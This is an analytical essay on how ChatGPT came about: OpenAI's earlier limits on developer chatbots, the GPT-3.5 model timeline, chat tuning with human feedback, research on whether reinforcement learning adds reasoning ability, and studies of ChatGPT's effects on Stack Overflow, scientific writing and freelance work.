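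OpenAI wrote to Rohrer that Project December broke its guidelines in "numerous ways" and offered to help him fix it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* lists three conditions: he had to stop letting users build their own characters, filter sensitive topics, and add a tool to monitor users. Rohrer refused to add the monitoring tool, Gadgets 360 (2021) reported, and OpenAI ended his access in September 2021. He called the company's staff "unimaginative, uncurious people" and accused them of searching customers' prompts for the name Samantha and closing any account that used it. The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI and called Project December a "snake oil project".

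Rohrer's objection to monitoring was reasonable, because it would intrude on conversations between users and imitations of the dead. But a bot that imitates a dead partner can lead to something very close to the attachment OpenAI had warned about, and without monitoring nobody would learn that a conversation had gone badly. Either way, OpenAI could settle the dispute by closing an account. It had no such power over the people who built web pages for GPT-2, because they had their own copies of the model.

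### DialoGPT, a chat model without its last piece

Microsoft had tried to limit a conversational model in 2019 while still publishing its weights. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2's design, trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. The researchers also published the training code but withheld the decoding code, which turns the model's predictions into a reply, citing "occasional toxic outputs". They offered a demonstration with toxicity controls to people they invited.

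By 6 January 2020, about two months after the paper, outsiders had filled the gap, and Microsoft was listing several of their decoding scripts on its page for the code. Microsoft's project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), links to one that is ten lines long. Shevlane used DialoGPT to argue that withholding information is a poor way to control a tool, because users can't generate any text without the missing code, but once they have it they can generate anything the model can produce, including the output that worried the researchers.

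OpenAI had published code for generating text along with the smallest GPT-2 nine months earlier, so Microsoft was stricter with a conversational model of much the same design. The reason may have been the training data rather than the chat format, since Reddit comments are often offensive and a model trained on them could produce toxic text in any format. Zhang and colleagues did name one risk specific to conversation, which was that the model tended to agree with unethical or offensive statements. DialoGPT is therefore some evidence that developers saw chat as an added risk, but weaker evidence than OpenAI's rules.

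### Why nobody else built it first

In a January 2023 interview, transcribed in *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he was somewhat confused that ChatGPT had surprised people. He said its model had been in the API for about ten months, and he had thought somebody would build a chat product on it. OpenAI "kept trying to convince people to build it", he said, but nobody quite did, so OpenAI built it itself.

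This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rules. For about nine of the ten months between late January 2022 and ChatGPT's launch, developers needed the company's approval before an app went live. OpenAI had told them it would rarely or never approve apps of the sort that let anyone chat about any subject. It reorganised its guidelines in March and June 2022 and may have softened the rules on chatbots then, though no such change appears in the change log. If the rules lapsed only with the October changes, developers had five weeks to release such a chatbot before ChatGPT launched. Altman may have been thinking of narrower chat products, or may not have known how strictly his reviewers treated general ones.

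The rules could also deter developers without OpenAI rejecting any applications. Anyone who read the guidelines, or read about Rohrer, had good reason to build something else.

Model quality was one of the other obstacles. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot before the API existed but had not thought the model good enough. He also recalled that copywriting was the only field in which customers had built a real business on GPT-3. DialoGPT offers a rough check, since anyone could download it without approval and nobody turned it into a mass product. But it was far smaller than GPT-3, so we can infer little from it about what developers could have done with the better models of 2022.

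Cost was another obstacle. The API did not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so a developer had to resend all of it with each new message. If a user and a bot each write 100 tokens per turn for ten turns, the ten requests add up to 11,000 tokens. On its pre-launch form, OpenAI priced its largest model at roughly $60 per million tokens, so that chat would cost 66 cents and a million such chats $660,000. Smaller models cost less, but some designs needed many requests for each message. The developer in *Safety guidance* was using at least a dozen, and expected the rate limits alone to keep his bot from being approved. OpenAI could offer a free chatbot without paying its own retail prices.

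It is less clear that demand was weak. Altman told Stratechery that developers kept chatting with the models in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out prompts, which he saw as a clear sign of demand. Yet most of his colleagues doubted that a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 would be very good, and many expected it to fail. Since people who worked with these models every day had such doubts, it isn't surprising that outside developers did not risk their own money on one.

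In 2020 and 2021 the model was probably too weak for a general chatbot to become a hit. By 2022 the models were better, and the rules probably mattered more, because they discouraged the kind of product that OpenAI later launched. No one can measure the rules' effect, because developers never had a long period with a good model and no review.

The rules show that OpenAI treated open conversation as a risk separate from the model, but not that it foresaw an audience like ChatGPT's. Developers could use GPT-3 to write advertisements with ordinary approval, but needed much stronger safeguards before letting it chat about anything. Most of the dangers OpenAI listed for chatbots were harms to the user, or to others through the user. Its concern about volume was the amount of text a spammer could produce, not the number of people who might want to chat. Altman expected ChatGPT to do well, but said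 in 2025 that nobody had expected it to do as well as it did. OpenAI did not necessarily contradict itself by launching a product it had discouraged others from building. It may have trusted its own training, filters and monitoring more than those of a developer it knew only from a form and a two-minute video.

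## What chat tuning and a chat window added to GPT-3.5

Altman claimed that ChatGPT's model had been in the API for about ten months, while the directors who came after Toner said more than eight. Jan Leike, one of the people who made ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that "the same basic models" had been available for almost a year. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology". Each of these accounts is true of some model, but they can't all refer to the same one. Developers could not build on ChatGPT's own model until three months after the public started using it.

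### What developers could use, and when

| Date | What opened | Who could use it | How OpenAI had made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT models, as the API's default | Developers | GPT-3, tuned on contractors' answers and ratings |
| 15 March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Developers | GPT-3.5 series, tuned to imitate good answers |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Developers | GPT-3.5 series, tuned with reinforcement learning |
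| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | The public, on a web page | GPT-3.5 series, tuned with reinforcement learning and dialogues |
| 1 March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Developers | The model then running in ChatGPT |

Altman's ten months go back to January 2022, when OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default after more than a year of beta testing. OpenAI had built those models from GPT-3, an older base model than the one behind ChatGPT. Heaven describes them as a version of GPT-3.5, which conflicts with OpenAI's paper. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI later applied the InstructGPT method to GPT-3.5, and its staff used the name loosely.

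The directors' figure fits text-davinci-002, which belonged to the same series as ChatGPT and was released on 15 March, eight and a half months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. Few developers could have known at the time that it was a GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI introduced it as a new version of GPT-3, in a post about editing and inserting text, and in December AIwire (2022) was still calling GPT-3.5 an update "that the company had not previously announced". The March post also introduced code-davinci-002 as a tool for writing code. It was the untuned base model from which OpenAI had made text-davinci-002, so developers could use both the base and tuned forms of GPT-3.5 that spring.

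Models in one series can behave differently. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and the model's own best answers, as VentureBeat reported, and used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* compares the two on a request for web application frameworks and the pros and cons of each. The March model, text-davinci-002, listed three frameworks with a remark that each had pros and cons. The November model, text-davinci-003, described each framework's strengths and weaknesses. Leike nevertheless wrote that the newer model scored higher with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable".

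Before ChatGPT, the closest model developers had was therefore text-davinci-003, which came out two days earlier. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an instruction-following model released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close" with a chat wrapper. He thought that model was good at writing and poetry but worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right and knowing its own limits. When Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model through the API, Schulman answered "not exactly". He did not remember whether OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 for fine-tuning, and he thought a developer would have needed several rounds of correcting the model's answers and training on the corrections.

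ChatGPT's model reached the public before developers, reversing the usual order of a staged release. The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) reports that before March 2023 people could use it only on OpenAI's website. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes gpt-3.5-turbo as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by then, so developers got the March version and never the original.

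ChatGPT is therefore an imperfect test of whether adding a chat window to an existing model is a significant release, because OpenAI launched the window and a newly tuned model together. Alder, the invented company, changed only how people reached its model when it launched its web page. The difference between OpenAI's models may have been small, though. OpenAI reported that early testers had moved from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo with only slight changes to their prompts.

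The choice of date also affects how fast AI seems to have been improving. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after text-davinci-002 and three and a half months after ChatGPT, so dating GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT's launch makes progress look more than three times as fast. Training dates give a third interval, since Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022 and GPT-4 in August. March 2022 is the better date for comparing what models can do, because outsiders could test GPT-3.5 from then on, while November 2022 is better for a history of how the public came to use these models.

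### How OpenAI tuned the model for conversation

OpenAI adapted each step of the InstructGPT method to dialogue. Trainers wrote sample conversations and could use replies suggested by a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT examples into dialogues, combined them with these conversations, and trained the model to imitate the combined set.

Trainers then chatted with the result. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and asked trainers to rank them. The reward model trained on these rankings gives every reply a score. In the standard version of this method, the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one reply to the other:

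P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that a trainer prefers A to B is 50 percent if the two scores are equal and 88 percent if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the trainers' choices as closely as possible.

OpenAI did the reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which changes the chat model's weights only a little at a time. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

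A reward model predicts which answers trainers will prefer, and trainers don't always prefer true ones. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that it had "no source of truth" during reinforcement learning. Trainers also preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, which made ChatGPT wordy. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" became common in its answers for a similar reason. Leike told Heaven that nobody had put it in deliberately, but that raters ranked replies containing it highly.

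Before the switch to dialogue, raters had to decide whether a model had continued a text helpfully, which Schulman called "a pretty poorly defined task" in his interview with Patel. Chatbot replies were easier to judge because most people already had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, and the model's behaviour became more consistent as a result. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to do things that matter mainly in conversation, such as asking what an unclear request means and saying that it is an AI system. Liam Fedus, another of its developers, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact", but he gave no figure.

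### Whether tuning adds ability

In the InstructGPT paper, contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They still did so when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples of what to do. The small model almost certainly contained less knowledge than GPT-3, but it followed instructions better.

The kind of task helps to explain this. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and 46 percent of those that contractors sorted by type were requests to generate text, such as a story about a bear at the beach. A model can do well on such requests without knowing much. Tuning at first made GPT-3 worse on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the reinforcement learning.

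Tuning made the model more reliable. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, as in a summary, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. GPT-3 could also produce a faithful summary, but a user who had not read the original could not tell which summaries were faithful.

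OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a more direct comparison, made on GPT-4. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the version tuned with human feedback averaged 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that tuning had not substantially changed the model's capability. Some individual scores changed more. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American exam for graduate applicants, rose from 57.5 to 67.5 percent, while the score on the SAT's mathematics questions fell from 91.4 to 86.2 percent.

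Tuning should also matter least on multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to pick a letter. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because its way of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but people who use a chatbot mostly want written answers.

These results date from a time when tuning mainly taught models to please human raters. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model has solved a mathematics problem or written working code. This training greatly improves scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models anything new.

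Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They gave each model many attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

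Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. In 256 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of solving each one at least once. If training raises its success rate to 60 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average on a single attempt rises from 1 percent to 30 percent, but its average with 256 attempts falls from 92 percent to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained versions solved more problems when they had one attempt or a few, but the base versions overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. When the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions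 in another test, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. They also found that training a model on the output of a stronger one could add new ways of reasoning.

Several replies dispute how far that conclusion extends. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model rewarded on simple tasks it can already do may learn to combine them into solutions it could not previously produce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models taken partway through their original training. Scores rose both with one attempt and with 32, although 32 is near the bottom of the range in which Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity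 in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method stalls. It explains that a model earns no reward for a hard problem it never solves during training, so it learns nothing from the problems that require new reasoning. To get past this, the paper proposes a planned sequence of training problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning depends on a few word choices. On 120 problems from an American mathematics competition, the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 10.0 percent on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4 percent of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4 percent.

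Just forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2 percent. Anyone who had access to a base model and knew this trick could use it, but the other substitutions required running the trained model alongside it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an early change affects everything written after it, so a few borrowed tokens can redirect a whole answer. Their experiment shows that the base model could do most of the reasoning once steered, but choosing where to steer is itself useful, and the base model did not do that unaided.

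The evidence suggests that tuning mostly made GPT-3.5's existing abilities usable. Schulman told Heaven that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not "differ substantially" and that ChatGPT was more accessible. The newer studies suggest that this finding may not hold for every later chatbot. A company that has put a model through extensive reinforcement learning cannot assume that the model has no new abilities just because developers already had the base model.

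The number of attempts also matters for a release. A programmer can request 256 answers through an API and have software test them, if the task has a checkable result. Someone chatting with a model usually reads one answer and may be unable to tell whether it is right. Raising single-attempt accuracy from 10 to 19 percent may not increase the number of problems the programmer can eventually solve, but it nearly doubles how often the chat user gets a correct answer.

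Improvements of this kind can also accumulate after a launch. Patel remarked that GPT-4's Elo rating, which is based on people choosing between two models' answers, had risen by about 100 points since its release, and Schulman attributed most of the rise to further training of this sort. A 100-point lead implies that people would choose the newer version's answer about 64 percent of the time.

### What the window added

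People could use a model without writing code before ChatGPT. Once the waiting list ended, anyone in a supported country could sign up and use the Playground, though few people outside the industry had reason to visit a page designed for testing prompts.

ChatGPT automatically resent the earlier messages in a conversation to the model, so a person could ask for a poem and then type "make it shorter". Developers who used the API had to resend those messages themselves, and Playground users could build up a conversation by hand, as a text for the model to continue. Chat tuning also helped, because training on dialogues had taught the model what to do with the earlier messages.

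People also needed less skill in writing prompts. If the first answer missed the point, they could say so and try again. Schulman told Heaven that users "can get to what they want by going back and forth". Some skill still helped. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the user rephrased it slightly.

ChatGPT was free during the research preview. In March 2023 OpenAI charged developers $0.002 per thousand tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo and said this was a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. A ten-turn chat that used 11,000 tokens would have cost a developer about 22 cents on text-davinci-003 and about 2 cents on the new model. OpenAI also said it had cut ChatGPT's running costs by 90 percent since December, so the free service had been much more expensive to run at launch.

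Sharing was easy mainly because users took screenshots of their conversations and built a tool for sharing them. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the days after the launch. A short exchange with a chatbot makes sense on its own, whereas a Playground prompt with worked examples needs explaining. A week after the launch, two outside developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, released a browser extension called ShareGPT that made conversations easier to capture and share, as TechCrunch reported in *ChatGPT* (2022).

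The chat window also gave OpenAI a direct way to collect feedback from users. OpenAI said it wanted "an accessible interface" so that users would report problems its staff did not know about. Users could flag on the page itself any bad answers or mistakes by the content filter, and OpenAI ran a contest that offered up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback. It had no such direct way to ask the customers of developers who used the API what had gone wrong.

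Schulman later told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that ChatGPT probably caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models "of similar quality". He also thought it made things up slightly less often, perhaps just seldom enough to be useful, and that users learned from seeing what others had done with it. His explanation is hard to test because OpenAI never released the chat window and the new tuning separately, and nobody knows how the public would have received text-davinci-002 on the same free page in March 2022.

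### Where the chat window came from

The chat window began in a research project on answering questions. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that looked up information with a web browser and was trained with human feedback. Schulman, who worked on it, told Patel that people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions, and that the model sometimes needs to reply with a question. His team therefore decided to make the next version conversational, and built it on GPT-3.5. They soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. Browsing became less important because the model already contained so much information.

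Lenny Bogdonoff, who worked at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, also traces its interface to WebGPT. In a memoir quoted in New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026), he recalled that most of his colleagues had not recognised its significance. Chat was one of several interfaces the company was trying, along with one that completed code and another that arranged code in blocks.

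People had begun the Playground conversations that Altman took as a sign of demand even though GPT-3 was "terrible at chat", as he put it in Inference by Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*. The InstructGPT paper contains some independent evidence that people chatted there. Most of its prompts came from the Playground, and contractors who sorted a large set of them by purpose classed 8.4 percent as chat. OpenAI had built the Playground for developers, and its rules at the time discouraged open-ended chatbots.

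OpenAI later brought the chat format to developers as well. The older models took a single block of text, but gpt-3.5-turbo took a list of messages, each marked with its sender's role. In 2023 OpenAI said it would concentrate on the chat format and had no plans to release new models publicly through the older one. It scheduled text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 for retirement in January 2024.

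Before the launch, OpenAI's staff treated ChatGPT as a small step. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven they had not seen it as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and they considered it safe enough. Employees and outside groups who tried to make ChatGPT misbehave got unwanted outputs, but of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. Schulman said OpenAI's limited evaluations had found ChatGPT a bit more factual and safer than other models, and the company released it.

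Those checks were a reasonable way to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of a model already on the market. They were much less useful for predicting how many people would use it or what they would ask. OpenAI did have a trial group, but Fedus and Schulman later gave different accounts of what the trial had shown. Fedus remembered the private beta as a sign that people might really enjoy the chatbot. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried it and basically liked it, "but no one really raved about it".

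## What changed after ChatGPT opened, and how much the interface explains

The public liked ChatGPT far more than OpenAI's trial group had. A million people signed up in the first five days, according to the Korean reporter 문 (2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*). By comparison, OpenAI announced in March 2021, nine months after the API opened, that tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3 and that more than 300 apps used it. Those apps had users too, so more people used GPT-3 than just the developers, but someone using a copywriting tool or a game had little reason to know that it ran on GPT-3.

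### Counting the users

The first million users were sign-ups, which include anyone who looked once and left. The best-known early figure, 100 million users in January 2023, came from analysts at the bank UBS rather than from OpenAI. Reuters reported that they estimated it from Similarweb's traffic data, and it covers everyone who visited during the month. OpenAI has since preferred to publish weekly users. Fewer people use ChatGPT in a given week than in a given month, which is why the total seems flat for most of 2023.

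| Date | Users | Unit | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million | Sign-ups in five days | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly visitors | UBS, from Similarweb's estimates |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
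| December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly users | OpenAI |

Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* gives the figures for August 2025 and February 2026, though 문 gives 500 million for August 2025. OpenAI gave the latest figure at a press briefing and said more than 100 million of these users pay. Bloomberg covered the briefing, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed Bloomberg's report.

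Growth has been uneven. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short in July 2026, according to internal figures reported in Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* mentions a backlash against the GPT-5 model and stronger competition, including from Google's Gemini, which had 950 million monthly users. Growth had picked up again by November, when OpenAI executive Adam Fry put the total at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

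These later figures are weak evidence of the chat interface's effect, since by 2026 ChatGPT also had far stronger models, phone apps, paid plans and a free tier partly funded by advertising. The first few months are better evidence because the model was still close to the ones developers had been using.

### What moved, and when

Many researchers have compared what people did before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The eight months before the launch can also help show how much the interface mattered, because developers could already use GPT-3.5 models while the general public mostly did not. If behaviour was already changing in those months, more of the change can be attributed to the models. If it changed only after the launch, something OpenAI added in November must have mattered.

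The best study for this purpose is *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). It compares weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, with posts on four other sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two of those sites were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly. The other two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, and OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so that holidays and other shared shocks cancel out.

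Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Before that, they had been falling by about 7,000 a year. Relative to the comparison sites, posting fell by 15 percent on average and by about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The true effect may be larger, because some users of the comparison sites also used ChatGPT, including people in Russia and China who got around the restrictions and surely some mathematicians.

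Before ChatGPT launched, posting on the five sites had followed similar trends. This is the most informative result about the months when only developers had the models, because Stack Overflow's users are programmers, who could have signed up for the API in spring 2022 and used it without a chat interface. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a related OpenAI model, had also been on general sale since June. Yet posting did not visibly drop until after ChatGPT opened. The weekly numbers fluctuate enough that a drop of a few percent could have gone unnoticed, but a drop as large as the later one would have been visible.

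The steady decline began about eight weeks after the launch. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the delay to gradual adoption, which seems right. It suggests that many programmers first had to hear about ChatGPT and try it, and that they were not already waiting for someone to remove an obstacle.

Researchers disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12 percent, while programmers' forums on Reddit lost no activity. They found that newer users were the most likely to leave. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, by contrast, found that posts by first-time users fell only about 8 percent relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people who had posted between one and 100 times fell by more than a fifth.

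This disagreement matters because a loss of beginners would fit the idea that ChatGPT mainly helped people who could not have used the API, while a loss of regulars suggests that even people with the skills to use the API had not bothered to. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for Burtch's side. An AI system sorted 54,600 questions by difficulty, and the share of basic ones fell from about a third before the launch to 7 percent three years later. But experienced programmers also ask basic questions when they pick up an unfamiliar language, so both findings can be right.

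Burtch and colleagues compared two winters and have no data on questions from mid-March to September 2022, so their study can't show how questions were changing in the period before the launch. Han and colleagues cover those months. They found that the code people pasted into their questions was about equally complex throughout the year before ChatGPT and became steadily more complex afterwards.

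### Machine-written prose

Scientific papers provide a second kind of evidence. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025). They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. Combining many such words, they concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024. The equivalent figure for words about COVID was 6.9 percent at the peak of the pandemic in 2021.

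The method is a poor test of whether anyone used the developer models in 2022, because that year is part of the baseline. If machine-written text had raised a word's frequency by one percentage point in 2022, extending the trend would have raised the 2024 prediction by three points, hiding three points of later use. When Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years, the words that rose unexpectedly in the pandemic years were almost all about COVID, and hardly any were the stylistic words that language models favour. This is evidence against heavy use in 2022, but light use remains possible. Papers also take months to appear, so authors had finished many 2022 abstracts before GPT-3.5 reached the API.

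A follow-up paper, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), used a tighter estimate. The word "these" should have appeared in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50 percent. The extra 17 points must have come from the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so models must have been used on at least a quarter of those abstracts (17 divided by 67). The estimate based on many words and whole papers was 19 percent for 2023, 52 percent for 2024 and 89 percent for December 2025. It began to rise in early 2023.

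Holzwarth and colleagues also found that use in 2025 was much higher in countries where most people are not native English speakers, at 72 percent, than in other countries, at 37 percent. Researchers who want their English corrected don't especially need a chat interface. The API had included a text-editing tool since March 2022, and a scientist in Seoul, for example, could have used it that spring. If many researchers did, these methods can't detect it.

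In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to an American consumer agency, 537,413 company press releases, 304 million job advertisements and 15,919 United Nations press releases, from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated how much of each collection a language model had written or heavily edited by comparing its vocabulary with that of human and machine text. For the complaints, the estimate rose from 1.5 percent before ChatGPT's launch to 15.3 percent by August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later. For one press release service, the estimate peaked at 24.3 percent in December 2023.

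These data cover the months before the launch, and the estimates stayed flat during that time. Liang and colleagues treat the 2 or 3 percent they found in press releases before ChatGPT as false positives. Some of it may have been real, since companies could already buy copywriting tools built on GPT-3. But any effect those tools had on how companies write was too small to distinguish from the errors.

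A weakness of the method, as Holzwarth and colleagues point out, is that its results depend heavily on the models and prompts researchers use to produce the sample of machine text. Two earlier studies of this type gave estimates of 35 and 18 percent for the same computer science abstracts. A sample from newer models might also miss patterns in older models' text, leading researchers to underestimate use in 2022.

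The timing also makes it harder to credit ChatGPT's page. Liang and colleagues date the surge in complaints and press releases to three or four months after the launch, or roughly March 2023, when OpenAI also opened the ChatGPT model to developers and released GPT-4. Some of the new text may have come from other companies' writing tools, which had just become cheaper and better. Use in complaints was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, at 19.9 percent against 17.4 percent, which suggests that models were reaching new kinds of people. But those percentages describe neighbourhoods, and the people who complained may not have been typical of them.

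### Freelance work

Online freelancing can show effects quickly because clients can stop posting jobs at once. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed one large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. It compared types of work that ChatGPT could do with types it could not, and reported that job posts in the exposed types fell by 22.1 percent relative to the rest (about 20 percent when converted exactly from the paper's logarithmic scale). Freelancers' bids fell by less, so more people competed for each job.

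That main estimate averages the fifteen months before the launch, so it does not show whether demand had begun to fall in spring 2022. A second test, for a break at the launch date, is more helpful. It showed an immediate drop of about 10 percent in job posts, followed by a further decline each month. The model alone is unlikely to explain an immediate drop, since developers had had access to GPT-3.5 since March.

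Other studies agree that writing jobs declined but differ on how much. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent within eight months, relative to posts for jobs that need more manual work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of Upwork, another freelance platform, in which exposed freelancers got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. The estimates differ partly because the first study counted job posts, while the second tracked freelancers, who could replace lost jobs with other work. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that completed jobs fell in business writing but rose in markets where ChatGPT mainly made freelancers more productive.

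The wider market was shrinking too. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork (2026), reports that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Attributing the whole fall in writing posts to ChatGPT would therefore overstate its effect. The paper's data start after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show what happened before it.

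In their February 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues also found that posts for related work fell 17 percent after AI image generators arrived. People mostly used those generators by typing a description and getting a picture, with little conversation. Easy public access to a capable tool can therefore reduce demand for freelancers even when the tool isn't a chatbot.

### Separating the causes

Free access, publicity and timing may have helped ChatGPT, along with the chat interface and the new tuning. None of the studies above can separate these causes, but some of the evidence narrows the possibilities.

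Price probably did not stop people from trying the earlier models. New API accounts came with $18 of free credit, enough for about 80 ten-turn chats at autumn 2022 prices. Someone who chatted every day would have spent that within three months, so ChatGPT being free must have mattered more for keeping users than for attracting them.

Publicity is hard to separate from access as a cause, because much of it came from users sharing their own conversations. The Russian and Chinese programming sites help a little in separating the two. Programmers there could read the same news about ChatGPT but had no official access to it. Posting on their sites held up better than on Stack Overflow, so news alone evidently did not have the same effect as access.

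Timing alone probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's success. Over the summer of 2022, image generators such as Stable Diffusion had gotten people used to the idea that a computer could make things on request, which may have prepared an audience. However, other text systems opened to the same audience in the same few months and had much less success.

| Product | Opened | Free to the public | Built for conversation | Model |
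|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to Transformer | 2019 | Yes | No | GPT-2, untuned |
| AI Dungeon | December 2019 | Yes, with paid extras | Partly, as a game | GPT-2, later GPT-3, trained on adventure stories |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Yes, in the United States | Yes | Meta's, 175 billion parameters, tuned on dialogue |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Yes | Yes | The company's own, built for dialogue |
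| Galactica | 15 November 2022 | Yes | No | Meta's, 120 billion parameters, trained on scientific text |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | GPT-3.5 series, tuned on dialogue and human ratings |

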